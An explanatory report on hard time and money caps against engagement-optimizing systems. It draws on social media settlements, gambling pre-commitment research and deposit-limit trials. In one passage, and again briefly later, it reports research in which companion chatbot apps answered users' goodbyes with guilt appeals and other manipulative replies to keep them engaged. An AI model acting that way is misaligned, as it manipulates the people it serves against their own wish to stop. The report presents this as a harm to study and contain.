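# Hard budget limits as protection against AI systems that optimize for engagement

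## What a budget limit is meant to contain

A budget limit is a cap on the money or time that a person can spend on a product over a fixed period, usually a day, a week or a month. Gambling venues and regulators have tried such caps since the early 2000s to keep players from losing more than they intended. Caps reached social media on a large scale in August 2026, when a US judge approved a settlement that limits teenagers in the participating states to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out the terms.

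A cap appeals to regulators partly because nobody has to understand the software or persuade a company to rewrite it. Someone counts what each user has spent and cuts off the service when the total reaches a set limit.

### Systems tuned for engagement

An engagement-optimizing system is software that chooses what to show, play or offer users to increase their time on the service, return visits or spending. TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless stream of videos, is an example. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. TikTok can still contest these preliminary findings.

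Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner in conversation, can work the same way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method from the company Chai Research. The researchers used signals from users' conversations to label chatbot replies automatically, then trained a second model to score new replies for engagement. The chatbot discarded its low-scoring drafts. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation grew by up to 70% and retention rose by more than 30%.

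Gambling companies tune their offers to individual customers. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, quotes an executive of the casino-games supplier Bragg Gaming on "AI-driven offers" that reflect "a nuanced understanding of player sentiment". An app built this way might offer one customer free spins and another a deposit bonus, depending on which is more likely to bring that customer back.

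All of these systems learn from people's behavior, which can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

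Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and counts only the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's own. After each video, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the video hooks the impulsive self, and the user watches the next one regardless. On average, the user therefore watches 1/(1−*q*) wanted videos, followed by *p*/(1−*p*) unwanted ones. Each video takes one unit of time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

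Some illustrative numbers, which are not the paper's own, show the divergence. Suppose *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten videos on average, and each wanted video is worth 1.5 units. With *p* at 0.5, the average session is 11 videos long and leaves the user 4 units better off. If the platform finds stickier videos and *p* rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 14 videos and the gain shrinks to 1 unit, but a dashboard that tracks engagement would show an improvement. At 0.9, a session would run to 19 videos and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the forward-looking self stops opening the app at all. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this quitting "cold turkey". In their model it happens even to a platform that wants its users to be happy, because the platform can observe only behaviour.

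Companion apps supply more direct evidence, because their users often say goodbye, which clearly signals that they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on popular companion apps, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative reply, such as a guilt appeal or a hint of something left unsaid. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, drove the effect. The tactics also made participants more inclined to abandon the app, which gives companies some reason for restraint, though they gain the engagement immediately and would lose users only later.

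Extraction is the money or time that a system takes from a user beyond what the user would have chosen to give if deciding calmly in advance. This is narrower than the economists' "surplus extraction", which covers any transfer of value from users to firms. If someone sets aside $50 for an evening at the slot machines and loses $400, the extraction is $350, because they had already chosen to spend the first $50. Usually there is no record of what the user calmly decided. Pre-commitment creates one by having the user fix a limit on money or time before a session begins.

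### Containing a system or redesigning it

Containment means limiting what a system can take or do without changing its objective. Under the Meta settlement, the software that ranks Instagram's videos can keep optimizing for whatever it did before, but only for two hours a day.

The alternative is to change what the system optimizes for. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. The European Commission is similarly pressing TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on how long they watch, Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals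 when they recommend content to children.

Redesign addresses the cause, and in the model above it does better than a cap. With *p* at 0.9, the user loses 4 units per visit on average. Lowering *p* back to 0.5 turns that loss into a gain of 4. The best possible cap, at five videos, yields a gain of only about 1.3, because it cuts off wanted videos as well as unwanted ones, and this user wanted ten on average. A cap also doesn't change what the feed shows. The Commission's complaint concerns long runs of videos about sadness or body image, and a limit of two hours a day leaves room for many of those.

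The case for containment is that redesign is hard to do and harder to check. Anderson and colleagues concede much of this. Outcomes such as regret arrive late and are difficult to observe at scale, so training drifts back towards whatever signal is plentiful, and retention targets and usage-based pricing push it in the same direction. An outside auditor would struggle to establish what a recommender is really optimizing, but could check fairly easily whether a fifteen-year-old's feed stopped after 120 minutes. However, a seller that still earns from every further minute has reason to look for ways around the cap.

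Regulators have mostly asked for both limits on use and changes to the feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) calls for changes to the recommender and effective screen-time breaks. The Meta settlement combines a time cap with an optional feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

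### Why gambling is the test case

Time caps on feeds and chatbots are too new to have much of a record, but limits on gambling have a long one, and three features of gambling make that record useful.

Gambling is a useful test of budget limits partly because its losses can be measured. A gambling account shows what its holder lost, to the cent, while no comparable record exists for regretted hours. (A machine that takes cash from anonymous players records only its own takings, which is one reason so much of the policy argument concerns registration.) Gambling also tests limits against a seller with a reason to resist them. An operator, meaning a company that offers gambling online or on machines, earns stakes minus prizes, which is exactly what its customers lose, so a cap that works costs the operator money. Overspending is also a real problem. *Pre-commitment systems for electronic gambling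 machines*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, a government research body, reports that machine players commonly spend more than they intended and substantially underestimate their spending. About 30% of weekly players experience significant harm.

Caps on gambling also vary. Norway imposes a maximum loss on every player of its gaming machines, Sweden has required players to choose their own maximum, and the Australian state of Victoria has offered a reminder that players can ignore. Governments have tried such a range of limits on few other consumer products.

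The analogy with slot machines has weak points. A companion chatbot can ask a departing user what is wrong, and the farewell experiments suggest that asking prolongs use. A slot machine only takes a bet every few seconds and settles it with a random number generator. Gambling products are becoming more like chatbots, since ACMA describes betting apps with chat assistants that suggest bets, and AI-generated dealers that respond to the player in real time. But most of the older evidence on caps comes from machines with fixed programming. A cap on a modern feed faces an adaptive optimizer, a system or a company running one that changes its behaviour when conditions change, including when somebody imposes a limit.

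AI products also differ from gambling in how users pay. Most charge a flat fee or make money from users' attention, and a monthly spending cap does nothing for a subscriber who pays the same for ten minutes as for two hundred hours. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and a spending cap could usefully limit only the purchases. For the rest, the cap has to limit time, where extraction is harder to identify. An hour at a slot machine has a predictable average cost, but an hour with a chatbot may help someone finish a tax return or keep them from sleeping, and a time cap counts both the same. Gambling results should therefore apply best to products that charge by use or sell extras, and least well to free ones.

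### Kinds of limit

A deposit limit caps what a customer pays into an account in a given period. A gross deposit limit ignores withdrawals, while a net one subtracts them, so a player who deposits $200 and withdraws $150 has used $200 of a gross limit and $50 of a net one. A loss limit caps stakes minus winnings, so it also covers money already in the account. Suppose a player deposits $100 in March, wins $400, and loses the whole $500 in April. A deposit limit would not have stopped play in April, because the player deposited nothing that month, but a $200 loss limit would have stopped it with $300 still in the account.

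Time limits cap how long a person can use a service, or close it at certain times of day. *Review of electronic gaming machine pre-commitment features* (Thomas, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) found that gamblers like and use time limits less than money limits, although time limits suit players who lose track of time, probably including many with gambling problems.

A hard limit stops further spending or use until the period ends, while a soft limit triggers a message and lets the user carry on. According to AIFS, Victoria's YourPlay system briefly disables the machine when a player reaches the limit, but the player can then click through the screen and continue. The European Commission similarly found TikTok's screen-time tools "easy to dismiss". Some recent packages combine both kinds of limit. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) describes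 a two-hour daily limit for the state's teenagers, alongside prompts to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes.

Hardness also depends on who can lift the limit and how quickly. Meta's cap is hard for a teenager, but the teenager's parent can switch it off. A limit that a gambler can raise during a losing streak is soft, even if the operator calls it hard. This is why Thomas and colleagues recommend that reductions take effect immediately and increases wait at least 24 hours.

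Finally, limits can be voluntary, prompted or mandatory. A user has a voluntary limit only if they seek it out. With a prompted limit, the operator asks each customer to set one, but the customer may decline. A mandatory limit applies to everyone, whether each user picks the amount or the state does. A full system requires everyone to register before playing, while a partial system makes registration optional, so a player who has reached a limit can remove their card and keep playing.

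Writers on gambling often use "mandatory" and "voluntary" for both distinctions at once. AIFS, following Australia's Productivity Commission, advises against the words altogether, on the ground that nearly every system lets players choose their own amount. Thomas and colleagues keep them but apply them only to the setting of limits, with "full" and "partial" reserved for registration. That usage is the clearer one, because the two distinctions really do come apart:

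| System | Registration | Setting a limit | Who chooses the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, machines from 2009 | Compulsory | Compulsory | The player, below a maximum that the state sets |
| Sweden, machines from 2013 | Compulsory | Compulsory | The player |
| Nova Scotia, 2012 to 2014 | Compulsory | Optional | The player |
| Victoria, from December 2015 | Optional | Optional | The player |

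The gambling card system in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia was complete on paper but had a gap in practice. Players could enrol without identification, so some collected several cards, none of which recorded all their spending. The province switched the system off in 2014 under pressure from gambling operators, who were losing revenue, and amid doubts that such a flawed design was reducing harm.

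### Where blocked spending can go

The extra cards are an example of leakage, in which spending or time blocked by a limit moves somewhere the limit does not count. Thomas and colleagues also warn that players who find a system too restrictive may switch to another form of gambling. Other players may set a limit so high that they never reach it.

The Meta settlement closes some of these ways around a limit. Time on Facebook, on Instagram and on any second account that the company detects counts towards one total, though time spent on direct messages does not. The largest gap is other companies' apps. Meta says that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," but it gives no figures and has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals under the same rules. The states still appear to have taken the possibility seriously, since the California Attorney General notes that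 the daily limit will fall from two hours to one if other platforms agree to similar terms.

A limit on one service may reduce the total time or money a person loses to systems that optimize for engagement, or it may only shift the loss to another service. Suppose a teenager reaches a two-hour Instagram limit at six in the evening. The third hour might go to homework or sleep, or to another feed that also optimizes for engagement and has no cap. Instagram's own records would look the same in either case. It is similarly unclear whether a gambler who reaches a loss limit with one operator stops betting or continues through an account with another.

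## What a limit can and cannot guarantee

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that second account. Suppose a cap stops any one account from losing more than *B* euros a month. A user has *k* accounts that the cap counts separately, and loses another *U* euros a month where nobody is counting, for instance on a cash machine in a bar. The most this user can lose in a month is:

*kB* + *U*

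If a person has only one account and all their play counts toward the limit, the bound is *B* regardless of the seller. A betting app could become twice as good at keeping people playing and still take no more than *B* from each of them.

But *k* and *U* can grow. If opening an account takes five minutes, the user can make *k* as large as they want, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. People at risk often hold several accounts. *Differences in online gambling expenditure* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) describes GamProtect, a scheme through which British operators share the names of customers they consider vulnerable. Operators flagged 5,527 people in 2023, and 66% of them matched customers at two or more companies.

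### Winnings that go back into play

The formula assumes a cap on losses. A deposit cap gives a weaker guarantee, because a player can also lose earlier winnings. The player who won $400 in March and lost $500 in April stayed within the deposit limit, but was down only the original $100 over the two months.

Someone who starts with an empty account and a monthly cap of *B* cannot lose more than *T* × *B* over *T* months, whether the cap applies to deposits or to losses. Only a loss cap also limits each month's losses to *B*, because a deposit cap still allows someone to lose money carried over from earlier months.

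Neither kind of limit caps the total a player stakes. British online operators keep about 4.2% of the money staked on slots, casino games and bingo, as Forrest and McHale (2024) report in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. A player who deposits £100 and replays every win until the money is gone will stake about £2,400 on average. At £1 a spin and one spin every five seconds, that takes more than three hours. Someone whose main problem is lost time can therefore still lose hours under a money cap.

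Under a gross deposit limit, a player who has used up the limit and then withdraws some winnings cannot deposit them again until the next period. Respondents to a consultation by Britain's Gambling Commission argued that this discourages people from withdrawing, according to the regulator's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025). If they are right, the limit encourages players to leave money in their gambling accounts, where a deposit cap does not stop them from betting it.

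### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a seller has 100 users. Five lose 2,000 euros each per month, and the other 95 lose 30 euros each. A regulator introduces a monthly loss cap of 700 euros per account.

| Situation | Five heavy users lose | 95 light users lose | Seller takes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 | 2,850 | 12,850 | |
| Cap, one account each | 3,500 | 2,850 | 6,350 | −51% |
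| Cap, heavy users have two accounts | 7,000 | 2,850 | 9,850 | −23% |
| Cap, heavy users have three accounts | 10,000 | 2,850 | 12,850 | 0% |
| Cap, one account each, light users' losses double | 3,500 | 5,700 | 9,200 | −28% |

If every heavy user opens a second account, the cap loses more than half of its effect. A third account removes the rest, because three accounts allow losses of 2,100 euros, more than anyone was losing before the cap.

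In the last row, no user loses more than the cap allows, yet the seller still recovers 2,850 euros a month. Each light user now loses 60 euros, far below the cap, so a regulator checking the accounts would find nothing wrong. The cap guarantees a maximum loss for each person, but it doesn't limit the total or determine who pays it.

### How a cap changes the seller's incentives

Suppose a phone call from an account manager costs the seller 50 euros and persuades a heavy user to lose another 200. Without a limit, the seller profits from the call. With a monthly loss limit of 700 euros, the call earns nothing once the user has reached the limit, so a seller who tracks returns stops calling. Software that learns from revenue can also stop messaging these users without anyone deciding that it should, because the messages no longer bring in money. This matters because the users with the most to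 lose are usually the most profitable to manipulate. The protection is incomplete, however, because the seller still profits from getting each user to lose up to 700 euros and from bringing them back when the limit resets the next month.

Suppose the call persuades the user to open a second account that the cap counts separately. The second account brings in another 700 euros a month, and it is valuable only because of the cap. Without the cap, the user would have split the same 2,000 euros between the two accounts.

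Economists measure this pressure with a shadow price, which is how much better off someone would be if a constraint loosened by one unit. In the example, raising the cap by one euro would let each heavy user lose one euro more, so the cap's shadow price to the seller is 5 euros a month. Light users add nothing because the cap does not affect them. If each heavy user has two accounts, the shadow price rises to 10 euros, because the extra euro applies to both accounts. With three accounts each, it falls to zero because nobody reaches the cap.

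The shadow price gives the value of the first extra euro. Getting around the cap completely would bring in 1,300 euros a month in extra revenue per heavy user, or 78,000 euros a year for all five. A stricter cap protects users better but also makes evasion more profitable. A cap of 1,500 euros blocks only 500 euros of monthly revenue per heavy user, while a cap of 200 euros blocks 1,800.

Capped customers can also take their money to a competitor. A seller has good reason to complain when they do, but much less reason when they open an account with another of its own brands.

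### How much revenue is at stake

Forrest and McHale provide the best measure of what a cap could cost operators. They analysed transactions in the year to June 2019 from 139,152 British accounts at seven large companies. Because frequent players were rare, they oversampled them, then weighted the results to represent 10.2 million accounts. They ranked customers by how much they staked rather than how much they lost. About a tenth of customers finished the year ahead, and their winnings reduced the companies' revenue, so a ranking by losses would have credited the biggest losers with more than 100% of it.

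The top 1% of accounts produced 37.4% of revenue, the top 5% produced 66.9%, and the bottom half produced 0.51%. Among individual products, the top 5%'s share ranged from 61% for bingo to 82% for virtual casino games. The worked example, where five users in a hundred supply 78%, is within that range. Revenue from mobile games is similarly concentrated. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026) reports that 5.5% of players generated more than 67% of the sector's revenue in 2018.

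But the sums in the British data are smaller than those in the example. The published averages imply that an account in the top 1% lost roughly £860 a month, and one in the next 4% lost about £170. Losses vary from month to month, but a cap of £700 per account would mostly affect the top 1%.

One person can also have accounts with several gambling companies. SBC News' *Nationwide data raises alarms about minority of UK gamblers* (2026) reports that the top 10% of gamblers among the customers of Nationwide, a British building society, spent an average of £745 a month. The top 10% of accounts in the operators' data lost about £180. Part of the gap probably arises because a bank's records include payments to every gambling company its customer uses, but payments also exceed losses whenever some of the money comes back as winnings.

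Forrest and McHale conclude that effective limits on losses or stakes would make these businesses unviable at their current size, even if regulators set the limits unexpectedly high. Operators therefore have a strong motive to resist or evade limits. Fines can counter that motive. British operators paid £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing heavily, and the largest companies then began to withdraw from some high-risk customers.

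What followed suggests that the last row of the table is hard to achieve in gambling. Bets and active accounts rose, yet the operators reported that revenue fell by about 16%. Doubling the losses of the lowest-spending half of accounts would add only about 0.5% to revenue. Bookmakers also cannot sell moderate customers a more expensive version of a bet, as brewers do with beer, because bets at the same odds are the same product. Software that adapts to each user may have more room to grow. Chai Research's scoring model made chatbot conversations much longer, although that was a gain in time rather than money.

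### Why people want limits, and why many never set one

It may seem odd that anyone would pay to have fewer choices. The usual explanation is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out the standard formula. If *u* is the pleasure or pain felt in each period, a person at time *t* maximizes:

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …)

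The factor *δ* represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The factor *β* reduces the value of all future rewards by the same proportion relative to the present, however distant they are. If *β* is below 1, there is present bias and plans can change merely because time passes, which does not happen when *β* equals 1.

Suppose another hour of play gives a gambler 10 units of pleasure tonight but takes away 15 tomorrow, when the rent is due. With *δ* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, the hour is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 tonight, so the gambler keeps playing. A week earlier, both effects were in the future, and the same hour was worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3. The gambler would have refused it then and welcomed a limit that enforced the refusal.

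O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging people's welfare by their long-run preferences, which means setting *β* to 1. By that standard, the extra hour leaves the gambler 5 units worse off. This is close to the idea behind extraction.

Economists call a person who knows their own *β* "sophisticated", and such a person can see a reason to set a limit. A "naive" person believes their future *β* will be 1. A naive gambler expects to value the extra hour at −5 when the time comes, and therefore to go home, so a limit looks unnecessary. Most people are probably somewhere in between, but even a small mistake can have the same effect. A gambler whose true *β* is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.7 predicts a value of −0.5 and also expects to stop.

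Some of the people who most need a voluntary limit are the least likely to want one. They may ignore it, or set it far above what they expect to spend because they see no danger in leaving room. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user quits an app that has become too sticky, but a naive user would keep coming back.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated users who learn alongside a recommender. The recommender learned by trial and error which of four kinds of content produced the best response. Many more of the simulated users became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy state from them. The simulation counts any user who fails to find the best strategy as addicted, so part of the result is built into the set-up. It still illustrates how a learning system can exploit a user's blind spot without having any concept of one.

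People use limits when someone makes it easy. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US adults, in which one group received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own phone apps. Use was optional, but 89% of the group used it, and participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. They also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, which suggests that they were partly naive about their own behavior. The researchers had guided participants through setting the limits, and they expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Most phones and platforms already offer similar tools, but few people use them.

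Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, shows that the theory predicts low demand for commitments even among people with considerable foresight. His model concerns putting off a chore rather than overspending. A person with a *β* of 0.7 has a task that takes $20 worth of effort on average, varying by day, and loses $5 for each day of delay. Even if a binding deadline is free and they foresee their procrastination perfectly, they prefer to stay flexible and wait for a convenient day. Charging $5 to set the deadline eliminates most of the cases in which anyone would want one, and fewer still remain if people partly underestimate their procrastination. Low take-up of a voluntary limit is therefore poor evidence that users have no self-control problem. Laibson does expect free or nearly free commitments to attract some users, and randomized trials of online deposit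 limits have tested whether prompts increase take-up.

### Spending that the user would endorse

A cap blocks spending that a person planned and can afford as well as spending they would regret. If one of the five heavy users in the example is rich and had set aside 2,000 euros a month for gambling, then the cap stopped that person from spending 1,300 euros as they wanted, and that part of the 6,500 euros saved was not extraction.

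Some people spend heavily without being harmed, and there may be many of them. *Gambling consumption and harm* (2023), a systematic review, cites a Finnish survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of those top spenders had a gambling problem. Forrest and McHale mention the "healthy and wealthy" high rollers whom operators would like to keep, and cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of gamblers who exceeded low-risk limits experienced harm. For social media, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of their participants and more than 100 minutes for another 13%. They take this variation as a reason to prefer tools that people can adapt to their own needs over broad, uniform restrictions.

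The objection is weaker when users choose the limit themselves. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies someone who expects to face temptation but also expects to learn something useful before spending, such as how much they need a holiday. The best plan for this person always includes a minimum level of savings, which amounts to a cap on total spending. Someone can therefore value flexibility and still want a cap, provided the amount suits them.

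Letting people choose their own limits doesn't protect naive gamblers, who see no need for a low one. A state can instead set one maximum and let people exceed it if they prove they can afford to, but sellers will want to help customers through the application. No limit can block all the spending people regret without also blocking some they endorse. The case for a strict maximum depends on how the harm to the heaviest losers compares with the inconvenience to people who didn't need a limit.

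A cap also does not stop a seller from extracting money from users who stay below the limit. If each of the 95 light users meant to lose 10 euros a month and lost 30, the seller took 1,900 euros a month more than they meant to lose, and a 700-euro cap would not have prevented any of that excess.

### Four conditions for a cap to hold

The formula *kB* + *U* fails if any of its three terms can grow. The limit *B* can grow in two ways, since the seller may influence it at the start or the user may raise it later, so the formula depends on four conditions.

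To be effective, a limit must apply to the total across all of a person's accounts, including bonuses, credit and any other way of paying for the same product. This requires reliable identification, which Nova Scotia's gambling cards lacked. Among the six countries that Auer and Griffiths compare, only Germany applies its limits across all licensed operators.

The seller must not influence the amount of the limit. A seller who designs the form can suggest a high amount, start the menu at 1,000 euros or decide what "limit" means. The Gambling Commission found that some British operators had begun to offer net deposit limits, which let customers deposit more whenever they withdraw money, under the name "deposit limit". New rules reserve that name for gross limits, which ignore withdrawals, and require operators to display gross limits at least as prominently as other limits. Some companies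 had to reintroduce gross limits to comply. The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) gave operators three more months for technical work, until 30 September 2026.

The user must be unable to lift the limit in the moment, and a delay can ensure this without making the limit permanent. In the earlier example, the gambler kept playing because the pleasure was immediate. If raising the limit takes long enough that the pleasure also lies in the future, the extra hour is worth −3 again and the gambler declines it. It is uncertain how long the delay needs to be. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of their tool with delays of two, five or 20 minutes, reasoning that a short wait may be enough if temptation fades quickly. British gamblers must wait 24 hours for an increase, while Dutch and German gamblers must wait seven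 days. Britain's Gambling Commission rejected a seven-day wait because it might discourage people from setting limits at all.

Waiting helps against a passing urge, but a seller can still be there the next day with a bonus offer. The central weakness of a limit that the user controls is that the user is also the target of the seller's persuasion. In most security systems, the attacker is not in constant contact with the person who controls access. The seller does not need to break a budget limit if it can convince the user to raise it, open another account or pay some other way. Companion apps that answer a goodbye with a guilt appeal already try to influence the same decision about whether to stop. A delay, or a maximum that only someone else can change, puts at least part of the decision beyond the seller's influence.

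Finally, a limit must cover all close substitutes to be effective. A cap on online slots does little for someone who is equally happy with online roulette. Laibson describes a similar problem with savings in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). He models people who protect their savings by holding assets they cannot sell immediately, and suggests that financial innovation may have lowered US savings rates by making this wealth easier to spend.

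Substitutes also affect what a cap should cover. Galperti (2015) finds that people with a weak present bias may want caps on particular goods, while people with a strong bias do better with a minimum savings rule alone. That favours a limit on total spending for people with the worst self-control problems. Most gambling limits are much narrower, and many cover only one company's website.

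## Limits that users choose: the online deposit-limit trials

Online operators can, at almost no cost, ask every customer to set a deposit limit. Randomized trials have shown that more people set limits when asked, but the trials provide much weaker evidence that those people then lose less money.

Few deposit-limit trials exist, partly because only a gambling operator can run one on its live site. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges*, a 2025 review of deceptive design on gambling platforms, includes just one randomized trial.

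### A question at sign-up

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested a prompt on new customers of Paf, a publicly run gambling company based in Finland's Åland Islands. From 2016, Paf's software randomly assigned everyone who started to open an account to one of four groups. The first group saw a question in the registration form about how much they were prepared to spend each week. The second saw it when they tried to make their first deposit, and the third saw it just after that deposit. The fourth saw no question and could find the deposit-limit tool only under a "Safe gaming tools" tab on their profile page.

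Customers could enter any amount or choose to decide later. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 of them, all of whom mainly played online slots.

| | No prompt | At registration | Before first deposit | After first deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,065 | 1,098 | 1,110 | 1,055 |
| Set a limit | 6.5% | 45.0% | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Limit-setters who reached their limit | 74% | 47% | 53% | 61% |
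| Limit-setters who raised or removed it | 41% | 31% | 29% | 39% |
| Customers who lost money overall | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| Median loss among those who lost (index) | 193 | 196 | 180 | 180 |

The losses are an index because Paf kept the real sums confidential.

The question at registration made people seven times as likely to set a limit, but their losses hardly changed. The share of customers who lost money was almost the same in the three prompted groups combined as in the unprompted group. Among customers who lost money, those who had been prompted lost about 8% less, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more. Total deposits and days gambled did not differ either. The researchers calculated that the data favoured the hypothesis of no difference in the size of losses by about 16 to 1.

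They repeated the comparison for the most active tenth of customers in each group, whose typical losses were about ten times as large. Again they found no effect, but only 312 of these customers had lost money, and the interval, from 30% less to 56% more, was too wide to support a conclusion about the most active customers.

After registering their plan, the researchers narrowed the analysis to slot players and replaced their main measure, an estimate of expected losses, with actual losses. Paf also funded the lead author's doctoral post. Neither the changes nor the funding gives much reason to doubt the result, since deposits and gambling days show the same pattern.

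### Why more limits did not mean smaller losses

Most customers picked realistic limits. The median weekly limit in each prompted group was €50, and about half the people who set a limit reached it at least once. Among customers asked about limits at registration, Paf therefore turned away a deposit from roughly one in five.

At that point the customer saw a message that the deposit was over the limit, followed by "Click here to change the limit." The site offered this option just when the customer most wanted it, but an increase or removal took effect only after seven days. By the reasoning about present bias in the previous section, a wait that long should outlast a passing urge. But the new limit apparently took effect automatically after the week, so a customer who requested a change in frustration on Friday night would get it the following Friday even if they no longer wanted it. For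 someone with a weekly limit, the wait was also no longer than the period the limit covered.

Between 29% and 41% of people who set a limit raised or removed it within the 90 days. Only 74 of the 4,328 customers lowered a limit without ever raising or removing it.

Many customers also gambled too little for any limit to matter. The median customer gambled on three of the 90 days, and a quarter never came back after the first day. Heavy gamblers who reached a limit could open an account elsewhere, which Paf's records would not show. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers most in need of a limit didn't set one, later lifted it, or chose an amount that did not restrain them.

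Another reason for caution is that the trial could have missed a real effect of the limits. About 35% of prompted customers set a limit, against 6.5% of the others, so the prompts created extra limits for about 29 customers in every 100. If each extra limit had cut that customer's losses by a fifth, the typical loss across the prompted groups would have fallen by only about 6%, well inside the trial's margin of error.

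The trial is therefore good evidence that this prompt did little for Paf's customers as a group, but weak evidence about what a limit does for the person who sets it. Ivanova and colleagues point out that measuring that effect would require a different experiment, such as randomly assigning people a mandatory limit of a certain size.

### Asking people who have already said no

Paf asked people who were already filling in a form, but existing customers are much harder to persuade. Heirene and Gainsbury ran a field trial with four Australian sports and racing betting sites, reported in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (2021). Since May 2019, Australia had required such sites to make each customer either set a deposit limit or opt out. The trial began five months later and studied regular bettors who had no limit.

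The sites sent messages to randomly chosen customers, by e-mail or inside the betting account. The messages described the deposit-limit tool, promoted its benefits or mentioned that other people found it helpful. Of the 22,743 eligible customers who received a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within five days. Of the 3,817 who received nothing, three (0.08%) did.

After the researchers adjusted for earlier gambling, a message multiplied the odds of setting a limit by about eight. But the absolute effect was tiny, since the sites had to message about 160 people for one more person to set a limit. Neither the wording nor the choice between e-mail and account messages made a clear difference. Customers opened only about 31% of the e-mails.

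Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*, chose their message more carefully. They surveyed 3,141 regular bettors to find the most persuasive wording, then randomly assigned people in a second sample to receive that text message weekly, fortnightly or not at all. Despite the paper's title, the trial did not test the opt-out rule, which already applied to everyone. Of the 1,249 people who began the trial, 660 completed the final survey four weeks later.

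The message had no detectable effect on whether people set a limit. Yet 18% of the participants who started without limits reported setting a deposit limit during those four weeks, with or without a message. The researchers suspect that their opening survey prompted this by making people think about their own betting. That is plausible, and it would mean that some questions about a person's habits can influence behavior more than advice does. But every participant took the survey, so the trial had no comparison group that skipped it. The researchers also had to rely on what participants reported, because they had avoided working with betting companies to stay independent and so had no account records.

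The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, got somewhat better results in two trials with British operators in 2018. Between 3.3% and 4.4% of customers set a limit, according to Heirene and Gainsbury. The operators' systems had flagged these customers as being at risk, so they may have had more reason to heed the messages. The wording again made little difference. Reducing the number of clicks needed to reach the tool increased uptake, but BIT found no change in how customers gambled.

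The timing of the request seems to matter far more than its wording. Bet365, a large British operator, told BIT that about half of its new customers set a limit when they sign up, which is close to Paf's 45%. In these field trials, no message led more than about one in twenty existing customers to set a limit.

### Large numbers in the menu

The design of a form can influence the limit that customers choose. British sites used to offer a drop-down menu, and bet365's went up to £100,000. The likely effect is what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Someone who scrolls past £100,000, £10,000 and £5,000 may feel that £500 is modest.

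In early 2020, the Behavioural Insights Team tested three deposit-limit forms in a field trial with bet365. The company invited about 45,000 existing customers without deposit limits to set one, and randomly assigned each to a form. The first form had the usual menu, the second had a menu that stopped at £250, and the third had an empty box in which customers typed an amount. All three still allowed limits of up to £100,000. About 4% of those invited, 1,731 people, set a limit.

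Customers could choose a daily, weekly or monthly limit, so the researchers converted every limit to a daily amount.

| Form | Median daily limit | Mean daily limit | Mean deposits in 30 days, all invited customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | £14.30 | £1,601 | £399 |
| Menu up to £250 | £8.30 | £231 | £423 |
| Empty box | £7.10 | £309 | £402 |

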